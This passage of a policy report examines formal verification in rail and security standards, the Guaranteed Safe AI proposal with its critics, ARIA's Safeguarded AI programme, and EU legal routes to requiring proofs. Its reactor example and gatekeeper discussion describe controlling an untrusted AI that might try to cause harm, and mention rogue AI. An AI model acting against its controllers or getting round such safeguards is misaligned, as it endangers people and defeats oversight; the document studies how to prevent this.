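| Formal methods for modelling | No recommendation | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Formal proof that configuration data are correct | No recommendation | No recommendation | Highly recommended |
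| Machine learning | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended |

Static analysis means examining code without running it, for example to find variables that a program reads before giving them a value.

A developer who doesn't use a highly recommended technique normally has to record the reason for choosing something else, and the assessor decides whether to accept it. No reason is needed if the developer uses a combination of techniques that the standard approves. For components at SIL 3 and 4, the standard approves testing and coverage measurement combined with either formal proof or static analysis. The assessor must accept either combination and checks only that the developer applied it correctly. A developer can therefore build SIL 4 software without a formal proof and without explaining why.

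The other two rows on formal methods are no stricter. The modelling table lists ten techniques as highly recommended, including flow diagrams and decision tables, and a developer needs only one of them. Neither approved combination of techniques for configuration data at SIL 3 and 4 includes formal proof.

The supplier's requirements manager writes the software specification. Different people must verify and validate the software, and an assessor from outside the project team judges whether it is fit for use. The assessor may work for the supplier, but only in a part of the organisation that is independent of the project.

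EN 50716 is a voluntary standard. Its legal effect comes from Directive (EU) 2016/797, which sets essential requirements for the EU's rail system. Once the Official Journal cites EN 50716 under this directive, it has the same status as other harmonised standards. The EU's binding technical specifications for interoperability can also make particular clauses mandatory by referring to them, but even then a developer could choose static analysis instead of proof.

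### Line 14: from a specification to code

The directive doesn't cover metros, and Line 14 is older than both the directive and the standard. RATP, the Paris transport operator, had its own reasons for wanting proof, which Bonvoisin (2016), in *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP*, traces to SACEM, a train control system from the late 1980s. After the planned tests, trials on the track revealed unsafe behaviour. Experts then used proofs, written without software tools, to find and fix safety bugs that the tests had missed.

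RATP later funded Atelier B, a commercial tool that supports a formal method called B. In 1995 it required its supplier, Matra Transport International, to use B for Line 14's safety software. The line opened in 1998.

In the B method, engineers start with an abstract description of what a program must do and turn it into code in steps called refinements. Each step produces proof obligations, which are statements the engineers must prove to show that the new version meets the requirements of the previous one.

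A simplified, made-up example shows the idea. Railways divide track into blocks and allow only one train in each. Suppose a program must tell a train in block b how far ahead it may go. The specification asks for a block t, no earlier than b, such that

every block from b + 1 to t is free.

This doesn't explain how to find t. The first refinement does: start with t = b and add 1 for as long as there is a next block and it is free. It produces three obligations:

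- At the start, there are no blocks from b + 1 to t, so the condition holds.
- If the condition holds for t and block t + 1 is free, it also holds for t + 1.
- The search ends, because the line has a finite number of blocks.

The next refinement stores the occupied blocks as a row of ones and zeros in the computer's memory. The engineers must then prove that entry i is 1 exactly when block i is occupied, and that every operation on the row keeps it that way. The description is now close enough to ordinary code for a program to translate it.

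Like other formal proofs, proofs in B rely on a specification that may be incomplete. The specification above omits the possibility that the train in front rolls backwards into a free block, and the refinement proofs can't reveal the omission.

*Validation and verification of METEOR safety software* (Boulanger and Gallardo, 2000) reports that Line 14's safety software consisted of 1,150 B components with about 115,000 lines. Matra's developers proved all 27,800 of the resulting proof obligations. They tested the functions of the finished software but skipped the usual unit and integration tests.

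### What RATP's own checks found

RATP tested the safety software itself instead of relying on Matra's proofs. Its validation team wrote separate models of the safety functions, used them to design tests, and ran more than 5,000 tests in a simulated environment. It made 400 safety criticisms of the specifications and found 110 anomalies in several versions of the software. Engineers corrected all the safety-critical anomalies before the final release.

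These findings seem to conflict with Line 14's reputation. Bonvoisin reports that the software has never needed modification since the line opened. In *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024), CLEARSY, which sells Atelier B, still credits the B method with more than 25 years of reliability and quotes an RATP official who said in 1998 that the software was "almost perfect the first time".

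Both accounts can be true. RATP's checks took place during development, so some of the anomalies may have come from versions that Matra hadn't finished proving. The good record in service is evidence for the whole process, including the 5,000 tests, rather than for proof alone. The 400 criticisms matter more to anyone who wants to copy the method, because they concern the specifications, which the proofs assumed were correct.

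The proofs also relied on assumptions about the track. Matra kept the code separate from the data that describe the line, such as the positions of blocks and points, and proved the code correct for any data that satisfied certain conditions. Correct code could still control trains using a wrong description of the line. RATP then built a tool that reconstructed the description of the line from the data in each computer and compared it with the original. Boulanger and Gallardo report that this reconstruction alone exposed "a great many errors".

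### Why RATP stopped requiring B

By the early 2000s, the only signalling suppliers using B were Alstom and Siemens, which had absorbed Matra's business. EU procurement rules required fair competition, so RATP could no longer insist on B. It asked in its tenders for B or another method with "an equivalent proving capacity", which the bidder had to demonstrate. EN 50128 recognised processes based entirely on testing, and some suppliers chose semi-formal methods, which use precise models but no proofs.

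RATP responded by making proof less dependent on suppliers' development methods. It gave two other suppliers, Ansaldo and Thales, a tool that could prove properties of software they had written in their usual way. In 2010, RATP itself also began proving properties of suppliers' software as part of its safety assessment. Bonvoisin reports that every use of this approach revealed unsafe bugs that the suppliers' validation had missed, in time to fix them before the trains ran.

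The first use costs about as much as conventional validation because engineers have to adapt the tools to the supplier's software, but checking later changes costs much less. RATP estimates that replacing validation tests with proof reduced the total validation workload by about 25%. This assessment isn't neutral, because Bonvoisin headed the responsible division and RATP has used the method for outside clients. But RATP also operates the trains and would face many of the consequences if the method missed a serious fault.

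### Common Criteria levels 6 and 7

Under the Common Criteria, by contrast, the developer or customer chooses how much assurance a product needs. The developer writes a security target, which describes the product's security functions and the threats they address. A specialist laboratory evaluates the product, and a certification body confirms the result. Common Criteria (2022) defines seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. A new edition, ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), appeared in April 2026 and keeps the same range, according to the standards distributor iTeh (2026).

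| Level | Evidence about the design |
|---|---|
| EAL1 to EAL4 | Specifications in ordinary language, with more detail at each level. EAL4 adds the source code of the security functions |
| EAL5 | Specification and design in a semi-formal notation |
| EAL6 | A formal model of selected security policies, with a proof |
| EAL7 | Also a formal specification of the security functions and a formal high-level design, with formal arguments that they correspond |

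The proof at EAL6 must show that the modelled product can't reach an insecure state. For a payment card, "insecure" might mean that one application can read another's secret key. The developer proves that the card starts in a secure state and that no command can take it from a secure state to an insecure one. Therefore, no sequence of commands, however long, can make the card insecure.

Neither EAL6 nor EAL7 requires a proof about the code itself. The developer must show which parts of the code implement which parts of the design, and this requirement is the same at both levels. Claude's proofs about open-source libraries go further because they cover the finished machine code, but the property they prove, that the library does not crash, is much weaker than the property that no application can read another's key.

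Products certified at these levels include chips for smart cards, data diodes (devices that let data flow in only one direction) and separation kernels (small operating-system cores that keep programs apart). *Common Criteria Compliance for the Trusted Filter at EAL7* (Watson and Wildman, 2008) uses the B method to write the formal arguments for another small device. *Common Criteria* describes EAL7 as practical only for products whose "tightly focused" security functions suit extensive formal analysis.

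The standard gives no prices or durations. It describes EAL4 as the highest level that a company can probably afford for an existing product line. A company seeking EAL6 or EAL7 should expect to design the product for evaluation from the beginning, and the standard reserves these levels for assets valuable enough to justify the cost. A company can also add a single requirement to a lower level, such as a formal policy model to EAL5.

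### Who decides what to prove

Developers usually write the security target, but others can write a protection profile, a reusable set of requirements for one type of product. *MILS Complete Separation Platform Protection Profile* (Furgel and Saftig) describes modelling a security policy for such a profile, which covers a separation kernel and the hardware beneath it. A shared profile makes it harder for each company to choose an easy specification.

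DCSSI's *Target of evaluation's security policies formal modelling* (2008), a note from what was then the French government's information security directorate, explains how France chose what to prove. The developer proposed which policies to model. The laboratory wrote its own ideal list of properties and compared it with the developer's. If the two disagreed, the certification body decided.

The laboratory also reruns the proofs with the developer's tools and checks any handwritten ones. It researches known weaknesses of the proof method, such as ways to introduce a paradox. It must examine all the assumptions and confirm that they don't contradict one another, because anything can be proved from a contradiction.

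The certification body could accept less than the laboratory's ideal, and could even consider the developer's costs if the developer promised to do better in later evaluations. This made formal modelling affordable, but also meant that two products certified at the same level might have had proofs of very different scope. DCSSI noted that version 3.1 of the criteria gave laboratories no basis for criticising the developer's choice of policies, so the French scheme kept that power through its own rules.

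The EU's scheme, EUCC, has applied since February 2025 under the EU Cybersecurity Act and Commission regulation (EU) 2024/482. It uses the Common Criteria to issue certificates at two levels, "substantial" and "high", depending on how thoroughly the laboratory looked for vulnerabilities. The "high" level requires at least the vulnerability analysis that the Common Criteria set for EAL4. EAL4 doesn't require a formal model, so a product can get a "high" certificate without any formal proof.

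EUCC certification is voluntary unless another law requires it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act allows the Commission to require certificates for certain critical products, including smart cards, but a certificate at the "substantial" assurance level could be enough.

### Machine learning on rails and in security products

EN 50716 does not ban machine learning from safety functions. "Not recommended" means that a developer who uses it has to record the reasons and convince the assessor. The standard gives four grounds for its grade:

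- The training data may leave out situations that occur in practice.
- Nobody can tell how much of the trained software the tests have covered.
- It is hard to check that the software has learned the intended function.
- Small changes to an input can completely change the answer.

These are serious problems, but the standard overstates one of them. It says that the structure of trained software can't be analysed, so static analysis can't supplement testing. The ACAS Xu proofs contradict this for small networks. A railway supplier could use such a proof to argue for an exception, but would still have to deal with the training data.

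A draft amendment would leave the technical requirements unchanged. According to *Railway Applications* (2026), a notice from the Estonian standards body EVS, the drafters consider standards for verifying AI in railways too immature to justify looser rules. They plan to clarify that the table containing the "not recommended" grade concerns the design of safety functions and does not strictly apply to support tools. An AI that wrote B proofs during development could count as a support tool, and the standard's separate rules for tools would then apply.

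None of the Common Criteria's seven levels is specific to machine learning, but the general requirements of the top two, EAL6 and EAL7, would exclude most of it. They require security functions with "minimally complex internals" and a complete mapping from design to code, and nobody can produce such a mapping for millions of trained weights. A company could more easily leave the model outside the security functions and certify the software that controls access to it.

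### Would the same conditions hold for AI?

Formal methods worked on Line 14 partly because the safety software was limited in size and rarely changed. Changes to the track data didn't require changes to the code. AI companies replace their models every few months, and the models are far too large for today's verifiers. Formal methods are better suited to the software around the models, especially the code that controls access to weights. Frequent updates to that software needn't rule out proof, because RATP found that checking changes was cheaper than the first proof. That advantage would disappear if each update also required a new specification.

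Railway engineers also agree on the main hazards, such as two trains colliding, and can express them in terms of blocks and stopping points. RATP's team still found 400 faults in the specifications. Nobody has a comparable definition of harmful advice from a chatbot, so specifying it would probably go much worse. The hazard for a sandbox or an update mechanism is about as clear as a train collision.

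The shortage of trained assessors might be easier to solve. Bonvoisin recalls that people with formal methods skills were hard to find until the mid-2000s, by which time RATP had been using the methods for more than 15 years. Universities and specialist companies later supplied them. AI can now write many of the proofs, but evaluators under the French procedure do much more than check proofs, including questioning the assumptions and asking which properties are missing. The EU's codes for AI assessors don't indicate who has these skills.

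Railway signalling also has few suppliers, which allowed RATP to pay for one tool and persuade several companies to use it. A handful of companies similarly lead the market for frontier models. The market for the EU's high-risk systems, however, includes small companies selling CV-screening tools, and most of these companies could not afford a team like Matra's.

The biggest difference may be how much the customer can check and control. RATP had its own engineers, could examine its suppliers' software, and could refuse to put an unsafe system into service. A company that buys access to a language model usually can't see its weights or the code that protects them, and has little control over how the developer works. A regulator that wanted to do what RATP did would need access to the software and staff who could write a competing specification.

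## The proposal to require guarantees: Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

RATP wanted proofs about software with a task that engineers could describe in terms of trains and track. Some AI researchers want to go much further. Under their proposal, called Guaranteed Safe AI, a powerful AI system should go into use only if its developer can give a mathematical guarantee about its effects on the world. Critics doubt that anyone can describe the world well enough for such a guarantee to mean much. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to a programme that set out to test the idea.

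The proposal starts from the limits of testing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote that current training methods for frontier systems "do not allow us to obtain quantitative safety guarantees of any kind" (quoted in The Next Web, 2024). This is still true of a language model's behaviour as a whole, but "of any kind" is now slightly too strong, since tools such as BEAVER can bound the chance that a model's short answer to one prompt will fail a fixed check.

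### Hardware that refuses to run unproved code

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) base *Provably safe systems* on the observation that even a superintelligent machine can't prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. They propose that AI discover a useful algorithm, rewrite it as ordinary code and attach a proof that the code meets a specification humans control. Secure hardware would check the proof before running the code.

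They would extend the same checks to physical equipment. In their example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make its DNA and spread the virus with drones. The design software, the data centre's chips, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety before operating, so the attackers would have to get past all four checks.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that deployed systems will generally not be neural networks, because language models look too messy to verify. Under their plan, today's language models could not run on the most powerful computers until someone had turned them into provable code.

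Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that proving systems safe is the only path to controllable AI. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. Since computers have a finite number of states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a capable attacker may find it. But the theorem only guarantees that a proof exists in principle. If a safety property held for GPT-2, a proof that checked all 10⁴⁸¹⁴ of its full-length prompts would exist, but nobody could ever write it down. Failing to find a proof therefore doesn't show that a system is unsafe, although the hardware Tegmark and Omohundro propose would still reject the system.

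### World model, specification and verifier

A broader version of the proposal came a year later from 17 researchers, including Bengio, Tegmark and Omohundro. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a guaranteed safe system by three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
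- The verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

The world model is the main addition to the proofs about neural networks described so far. Local robustness doesn't require one because it concerns only a network's inputs and outputs, but a verifier needs one to evaluate a requirement such as "no one gets hurt", which depends on the consequences of those outputs.

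The guarantee can be absolute, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or even an estimate of that limit that becomes accurate with more computing time. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives some of the levels.

| Component | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
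| Specification (0 to 7) | 2: ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI | 3: handwritten formal rules for a few limited properties | 7: everything that humans might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | 2: a standard set of tests | 5: automated attacks that also use the system's internal states | 9: a sound limit on the probability of failure |

Level 5 for world models uses no model, because the specification holds in every possible world. Level 10 for verifiers adds a proof short enough for a person to check. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A developer can mix levels within one system, for instance with a strict model of the sensors and a looser one of the people nearby.

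### A reactor with an untrusted controller

A made-up chemical reactor shows how the components fit together. An AI system adjusts the cooling to save energy, and the reactor becomes dangerous above 100°C.

In the world model, the reaction adds between 0 and 3 degrees a minute, and the cooling can remove between 0 and 5. The model doesn't predict the exact heating or assign probabilities within its range. The specification is that the temperature never exceeds 100 degrees.

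Suppose the AI is a neural network too large to verify. The engineers put a simple program between it and the reactor. The program reads the temperature once a minute. If the temperature is 95 or below, the AI may set the cooling to any level until the next reading. If it is above 95, the program overrides the AI and turns the cooling to maximum.

If the reactor starts at 95 or below, it can gain at most 3 degrees before the next reading, so it reaches at most 98. Maximum cooling then removes 5 degrees a minute while the reaction adds at most 3, so the temperature falls by at least 2 degrees a minute until the AI takes over again. This proves that the temperature never passes 98 with any possible AI, including one that is trying to cause an explosion. The switching point matters, because if the engineers had chosen 98 instead of 95, the temperature could have reached 101.

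If experts had audited the model, this example would be at about level 3 for the world model, level 3 for the specification and level 10 for the verifier. The specification covers only temperature, so the AI could still ruin the product or waste energy.

The world model could also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for this. If the model fails with probability at most ε in each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability of at least

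(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A year has 525,600 minutes, so the guarantee for a year is only about 59% if ε is one in a million, and 99.95% if ε is one in a billion.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original plan for ARIA's programme, includes an example specification that limits the probability of harm to one in 10,000. To meet that limit over a year, the engineers would need an ε of about one in five billion. To show this at 95% confidence by observation alone, they would have to watch the reactor for 30,000 years without the model failing once. In practice, they would calculate the most heat that the chemicals could release. The guarantee would then depend on the chemistry being right and on nobody loading the wrong ingredients.

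Dalrymple's specification also shows how easily a formula can go wrong. It counts only people whom the AI would harm but who would be unharmed if it did nothing. That is sensible for a system that gives optional advice. But if doing nothing meant leaving the reactor without cooling, an AI that let the reactor overheat would count as harmless, because the reactor would have overheated anyway. The engineers would need to compare the AI with the existing controller instead.

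### What the authors ask of the law

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to have to demonstrate that their AI systems are safe if the systems exceed some threshold of risk or capability. Society would decide how much risk to accept, for example by setting a maximum annual rate for accidents of a given size. The developer would have to disclose every assumption behind its guarantee, and the regulator could reject any it found unacceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this approach with the probabilistic safety assessments that other safety-critical industries already use.

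Proponents of Guaranteed Safe AI also expect the cost per system to fall, because a company has to repeat a thorough set of tests for each new model but could reuse a good specification and verifier. Countries that don't trust each other could use certificates to verify an agreement on AI, since anyone can check a certificate. Nuclear treaties similarly depend on each side being able to check the other's activities.

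Tegmark and Omohundro make a more specific request. They compare AI with medicines, which a company may sell in the United States only after satisfying experts at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A developer of potentially harmful AI would likewise have to prove that it met standards "agreed upon by society". The law would require every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to ensure that the hardware ran only code with a proof of compliance, which would make enforcement automatic.

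The comparison with medicines supports making the developer produce the evidence, but not accepting only mathematical proof. Drug companies show safety through clinical trials, which yield statistical evidence, and some approved drugs later turn out to be harmful. The FDA's experts can also weigh a drug's risks against its benefits, whereas a chip can only check whether a proof meets the standard. A mistake in the standard would affect every covered machine until somebody corrected it. Tegmark and Omohundro would allow corrections by giving the hardware formal rules for changing its own rules, such as a voting procedure, but those rules would also have to be specified correctly.

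### Can anyone model the world closely enough?

Engineers can completely define the rules of a computer program because people designed those rules, but nobody has a complete set of rules for a human body or a city street. A proof about a simplified model of either may not apply to the real one.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, makes this objection about DNA. He maintains Hypothesis, a widely used software-testing tool, and says he likes formal verification but thinks many papers claim too much for it. Tegmark and Omohundro propose making synthesisers prove that DNA is safe for humans, which Hatfield-Dodds considers far beyond current science. Biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and he estimates that the proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

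Dalrymple and colleagues' easiest example, a synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens, avoids most of this difficulty. A machine can compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and engineers could prove that the comparison never misses a match. This answers the objection only for sequences on the list, which won't include a virus that somebody has just invented. Supporters of the approach go further and propose rejecting any sequence whose proteins might help a virus enter a human cell, even if that also blocks some useful gene therapies. This would require a reliable model of how proteins interact, though not a simulation of the whole body, and it would miss toxins that harm people in other ways.

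Dalrymple and colleagues also argue more generally that the AI systems people fear most are those that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if such plans are possible, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible too. This is the weakest of their replies, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every plan that might work. An AI could also have an excellent model of the world in its weights that no human could audit.

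Incomplete data cause a separate problem. Even with perfect laws of physics, a verifier could not determine whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this and would use ranges and cautious assumptions where facts are missing. That works well for the reactor. If the thermometer can be wrong by one degree, the engineers can switch to maximum cooling when it reads above 94, and the proof still holds.

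The same method can make a guarantee useless when the ranges are wide. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by listing everything they might do, without guessing how likely each action is. If the list for a self-driving car includes stepping off the pavement at any moment, it is possible to prove that the car will never hit anyone only if it crawls past every pedestrian. Leaving that action out means the proof doesn't cover a common kind of accident.

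### What happens when the world changes

The assumptions behind a proof can stop being true, even though the proof itself remains valid. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warns that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant "when physics next gets revised". Dalrymple and colleagues reply that today's theories are already accurate enough in the conditions where AI systems operate, and that the specification can require a system to stay within those conditions. This reply is convincing about physics, but ordinary changes, such as the reactor's pump wearing out or a new supplier delivering a more reactive chemical, are a bigger threat to most guarantees.

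Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring the system and switching to a trusted backup if the measurements don't fit the world model. A guarantee could also expire on a fixed date, after which the system would shut down or enter a safe mode unless the developer had verified it again. Shorter periods are easier to verify because less can happen in them.

This is a good answer for systems that have a safe state to return to. If the reactor heats by 4 degrees in one minute, the monitor can detect that the model is wrong and stop the process in time. It is a poor answer where a single output can do irreversible damage, because nobody can take back DNA that a synthesiser has shipped or instructions that a chatbot user has read.

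A buyer also has to know that the proof applies to the machine they are buying. An inspector can check software by comparing two files, but for a synthesiser or a reactor, somebody has to keep inspecting the wiring, valves and sensors. Nora Ammann lists this as an open problem in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for the ARIA programme she now directs. She is also one of the framework's 17 authors.

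### Does the proof add anything to threat modelling?

Hatfield-Dodds mainly objects that the framework moves the difficulty instead of removing it. A developer who has a world model, a specification and a proof must still convince everyone else that the model matches reality. He would prefer developers to spend the time on threat modelling, listing what could go wrong and explaining why it would or wouldn't happen.

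Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They are right, but a written threat model also makes assumptions explicit, so this argument doesn't show why anyone needs the proof.

The reactor example gives a better reason. Hatfield-Dodds is right that most of the difficulty is in the model, since the proof takes four sentences and justifying the limit of 3 degrees a minute could take months. But an engineer who only listed the threats could easily have written "the backup takes over before the reactor gets too hot" and set the switch at 98. The proof shows that 98 is too high and identifies exactly which numbers the reactor's safety depends on. The engineers would learn from threat modelling that someone might load the wrong chemical. They need both methods, and where nobody can write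 a credible world model, threat modelling is more useful.

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that even a small language model has far too many weights to verify. This is a strong objection to proving properties of the model itself, but the framework doesn't require such proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues would let the verifier check the system's outputs, however the AI produced them. The proof about the reactor, for example, doesn't involve the AI's weights.

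His remaining objections apply mostly to plans like Tegmark and Omohundro's, in which people use AI to write verified software instead of deploying the AI itself. He supports writing such software but doubts that it can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He adds that a user can easily turn a tool that only gives advice into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and having a robot carry it out. Tegmark and Omohundro reply to the first point that neural networks are special because of how they learn, not how they run, so verified code could be just as fast once AI had discovered the algorithm. That may be true of simple tasks such as adding binary numbers, but nobody has produced such code for the abilities that make language models valuable.

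The Guaranteed Safe AI framework is of little use for chatbots because, as Dalrymple and colleagues concede, robustly defining harmful advice would require a very detailed world model.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

David Dalrymple designed ARIA's programme to answer critics with a demonstration. His 2024 plan described a "gatekeeper", an AI-built safeguard that would let an autonomous system operate only if a proof showed the risk was below an agreed limit. AI would help experts write the world model and search for the proof, and a small, verified program would check it. The plan called for at least one system that outperformed existing operations in a field where full use could be worth billions of pounds.

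He also wanted rival countries and companies to agree to use frontier AI only in this way. He calculated that they might find it in their interest to do so if gatekeepers could make the world safe from rogue AI in under 15 years and, in the meantime, earn more than about 5% of what unrestricted AI would be worth.

The programme has since changed a great deal.

| | 2024 plan | 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
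| Main aim | Show that AI can run critical systems under guarantees, and build a consensus for gatekeepers | Make formal modelling and verification much faster and cheaper, to strengthen society's defences |
| Training AI controllers that are easy to verify | A separate technical area, with £18 million | Cancelled, and the money moved to software tools |
| First applications | Candidates included power grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks | Cybersecurity |

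The first cut came in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought many of the abilities the programme had planned to develop would soon arrive anyway. He had also come to believe that ARIA would more likely than not have rejected every applicant for the funding.

ARIA then dropped the planned second round of funding for physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI "might not be made openly available". Open availability is a serious problem for any gatekeeper, because a company that puts its own model behind one protects nobody from a person who downloads a similar model and runs it without one. Tegmark and Omohundro's rule for hardware is meant to close this gap, but it would need nearly every country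 and chip maker to cooperate. Ammann's plan concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

The results on physical systems are modest so far. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine teams that ARIA funded to work on applications. One of them, SAILS, interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their processes and identified promising uses. It is now building and testing products with industrial partners. The goal in the 2024 plan was for an organisation to run such a system in daily production.

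The tools may turn out to be more important. Ammann's plan relies heavily on certificates, which are compact mathematical objects, hard to find but easy to check. For the reactor, the certificate is the statement that the temperature is never above 98. Once somebody proposes it, a checker only needs to confirm that the reactor starts below 98 and that no permitted one-minute step can take it from below 98 to above. A power grid has thousands of changing quantities, and no engineer could guess a suitable certificate for it. The plan is to train a neural network to find one and use a small, trusted program to check it. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists work on a version for systems with random behaviour.

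For cybersecurity, ARIA has given eight projects a total of £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove the security of software and hardware that people use. Their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android phones. The teams work in eight-week sprints so that they can raise their ambitions as AI improves, according to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. In an encouraging precedent, verified components in HACMS, an American military research programme, withstood sustained attacks by expert hackers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

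ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to any failure to model the physical world, so they don't prove the critics right. They do move the programme towards problems that the critics always thought suitable for proof. Hatfield-Dodds describes himself as broadly a fan of using AI to write verified software, and the proofs about 123 open-source libraries show that this can work on a large scale. The harder claim, that an AI system can control something like a power grid under a guarantee that a regulator should believe, remains largely untested. Ammann's plan still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later targets, but the programme ends in December 2027.

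## Legal instruments that could require formal verification

A law that told AI companies to "use formal methods where appropriate" would change little, because a company could comply by proving something trivial about an unimportant program. To have any effect, the law or a document beneath it would have to settle six matters:

- which component the proof concerns
- which property it must establish, and under what settings and assumptions
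- who writes the specification, and whether they finish it before the proof work starts
- who checks the proof and reviews its assumptions
- what the company must do after an update
- when the company may go without a proof, and what it must offer instead.

Legislators can create a duty to use formal verification and decide who enforces it, but they are poorly placed to write a formal specification, which may run to hundreds of lines. Standards bodies can write one, but companies are usually free to comply in another way. A workable duty would therefore probably need a short rule in binding law and a specification in a lower-level instrument.

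### Eight instruments

| Instrument | Legal basis | Who adopts it | How long it takes | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment to the EU AI Act | Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union | Parliament and Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Eight months for the 2026 amendment, over three years for the Act itself | Fully |
| Delegated act | Articles 11, 43 and 97 of the Act | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Drafting, then three to six months for objections | Fully, but only on certain subjects |
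| Harmonised standard | Article 40 of the Act | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | More than three years so far for the first set | Voluntary, with a presumption of compliance |
| Common specification | Article 41 of the Act | Commission, with a committee of member states | No fixed period, and only if standards fail | A company must follow it or justify an equivalent |
| Sector approval rule | Laws on vehicles, aircraft and other products | UN bodies, the Commission or an agency | From under a year to about ten years | A product without approval can't go on sale |
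| US licensing statute | Congress's power over interstate commerce | Congress, then an agency for the details | Unpredictable | Fully |
| Public procurement | Procurement law and the contract | The buyer | One tender | Only on the winning bidder |
| Liability rule or safe harbour | Statute or case law | Legislators and courts | Often years | Indirectly, through the cost of losing a lawsuit |

### Amending the Act or its annexes

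The most direct method would be to add a sentence to Article 15, the Act's rule on robustness and cybersecurity. The EU can amend the Act quickly, as it did in 2026. The Commission proposed that amendment on 19 November 2025, according to *Technical documentation (Annex IV)*, a compliance firm's guide. The European Union text records Parliament's position on 16 June 2026, and the amendment was in force by the end of July. It mostly postponed and simplified duties, and everyone involved faced a deadline in August. A proposal to add an expensive duty would have less support and no deadline, so it would probably take longer.

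Delegated acts are quicker because Article 290 of the Treaty allows legislators to let the Commission change non-essential parts of a law by itself. The amended Article 97 of the AI Act gives the Commission most of these powers until August 2029 and extends them automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either institution can revoke a power at any time, or block an individual act within three months, or six if one of them asks for more time.

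These powers are narrower than they might seem. Under paragraph 3 of Article 11 (European Commission, *Article 11*), the Commission can amend Annex IV, which lists what a technical file must contain, so that the file has "all the information necessary to assess the compliance of the system". The Commission could use this power to make a provider that relies on a proof submit the specification, the assumptions and the proof itself in a form that a checker can read. It probably couldn't make a provider without a proof produce one, because Annex IV is about information and Article 15 would still require only an "appropriate" level of robustness.

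The European Commission's *Article 43* page lists two further powers, which the 2026 amendment left unchanged. One lets the Commission update the assessment procedures in Annexes VI and VII "in light of technical progress". Annex VII currently lets a notified body access a model's weights only after all other reasonable methods have failed. The Commission could argue that verifiers have improved enough to make this access a normal step for small networks, but providers would object that this changes an essential protection for trade secrets.

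The Commission could use its other power to replace self-assessment with assessment by a notified body for tools such as CV screeners. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. An outside assessor would be useful for checking proofs, but the change would not specify any property for the assessor to check.

The Commission has no power under Article 97 to amend Article 15. It also could not easily add a code for assessors who understand proofs, because its new power over the list of codes covers only types of AI system.

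Machinery is a partial exception, because the Commission itself must write the safety requirements for high-risk AI in machinery, by delegated act. It could define precisely what the software that stops a robot arm must do when a person comes near. But the requirements must reflect those in the AI Act and give a consistent level of protection, so manufacturers could challenge a general requirement for formal proof on the grounds that it goes further than the Act.

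### Standards and the fallback

A harmonised standard is the natural place for a definition of robustness that a verifier could use. The amended Article 40 now requires the Commission to ask the standards bodies, "without undue delay", for standards that help companies meet the AI Act and the EU's product laws together. The Commission could use such a request to seek formal definitions and to name the components for which the standard should call for a proof, such as a small network that controls a lift.

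The standards bodies can refuse a request, however, and companies don't have to follow the finished standard.

Common specifications put more pressure on companies. According to the European Commission's *Article 41* page, a provider that doesn't follow one must "duly justify" that its own solution meets the Act's requirements at least equally well. If a specification required proof that a stop button always works, a provider with only test results would struggle to justify them as equivalent. Of the Commission's existing powers under the Act, the power to adopt common specifications comes closest to letting it require proof.

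The Commission can adopt its own specification only if it has first requested a harmonised standard and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline, departed from the request or dealt inadequately with fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable standard in the Official Journal, and none likely to appear there within a reasonable time. When one does appear, the Commission has to repeal the matching part of its specification. The Act's recitals describe this power as "an exceptional fall back solution" (European Union, 2024).

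MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* reports that, despite delays to AI standards, the Commission was not considering common specifications for high-risk systems when officials spoke to EU lawmakers.

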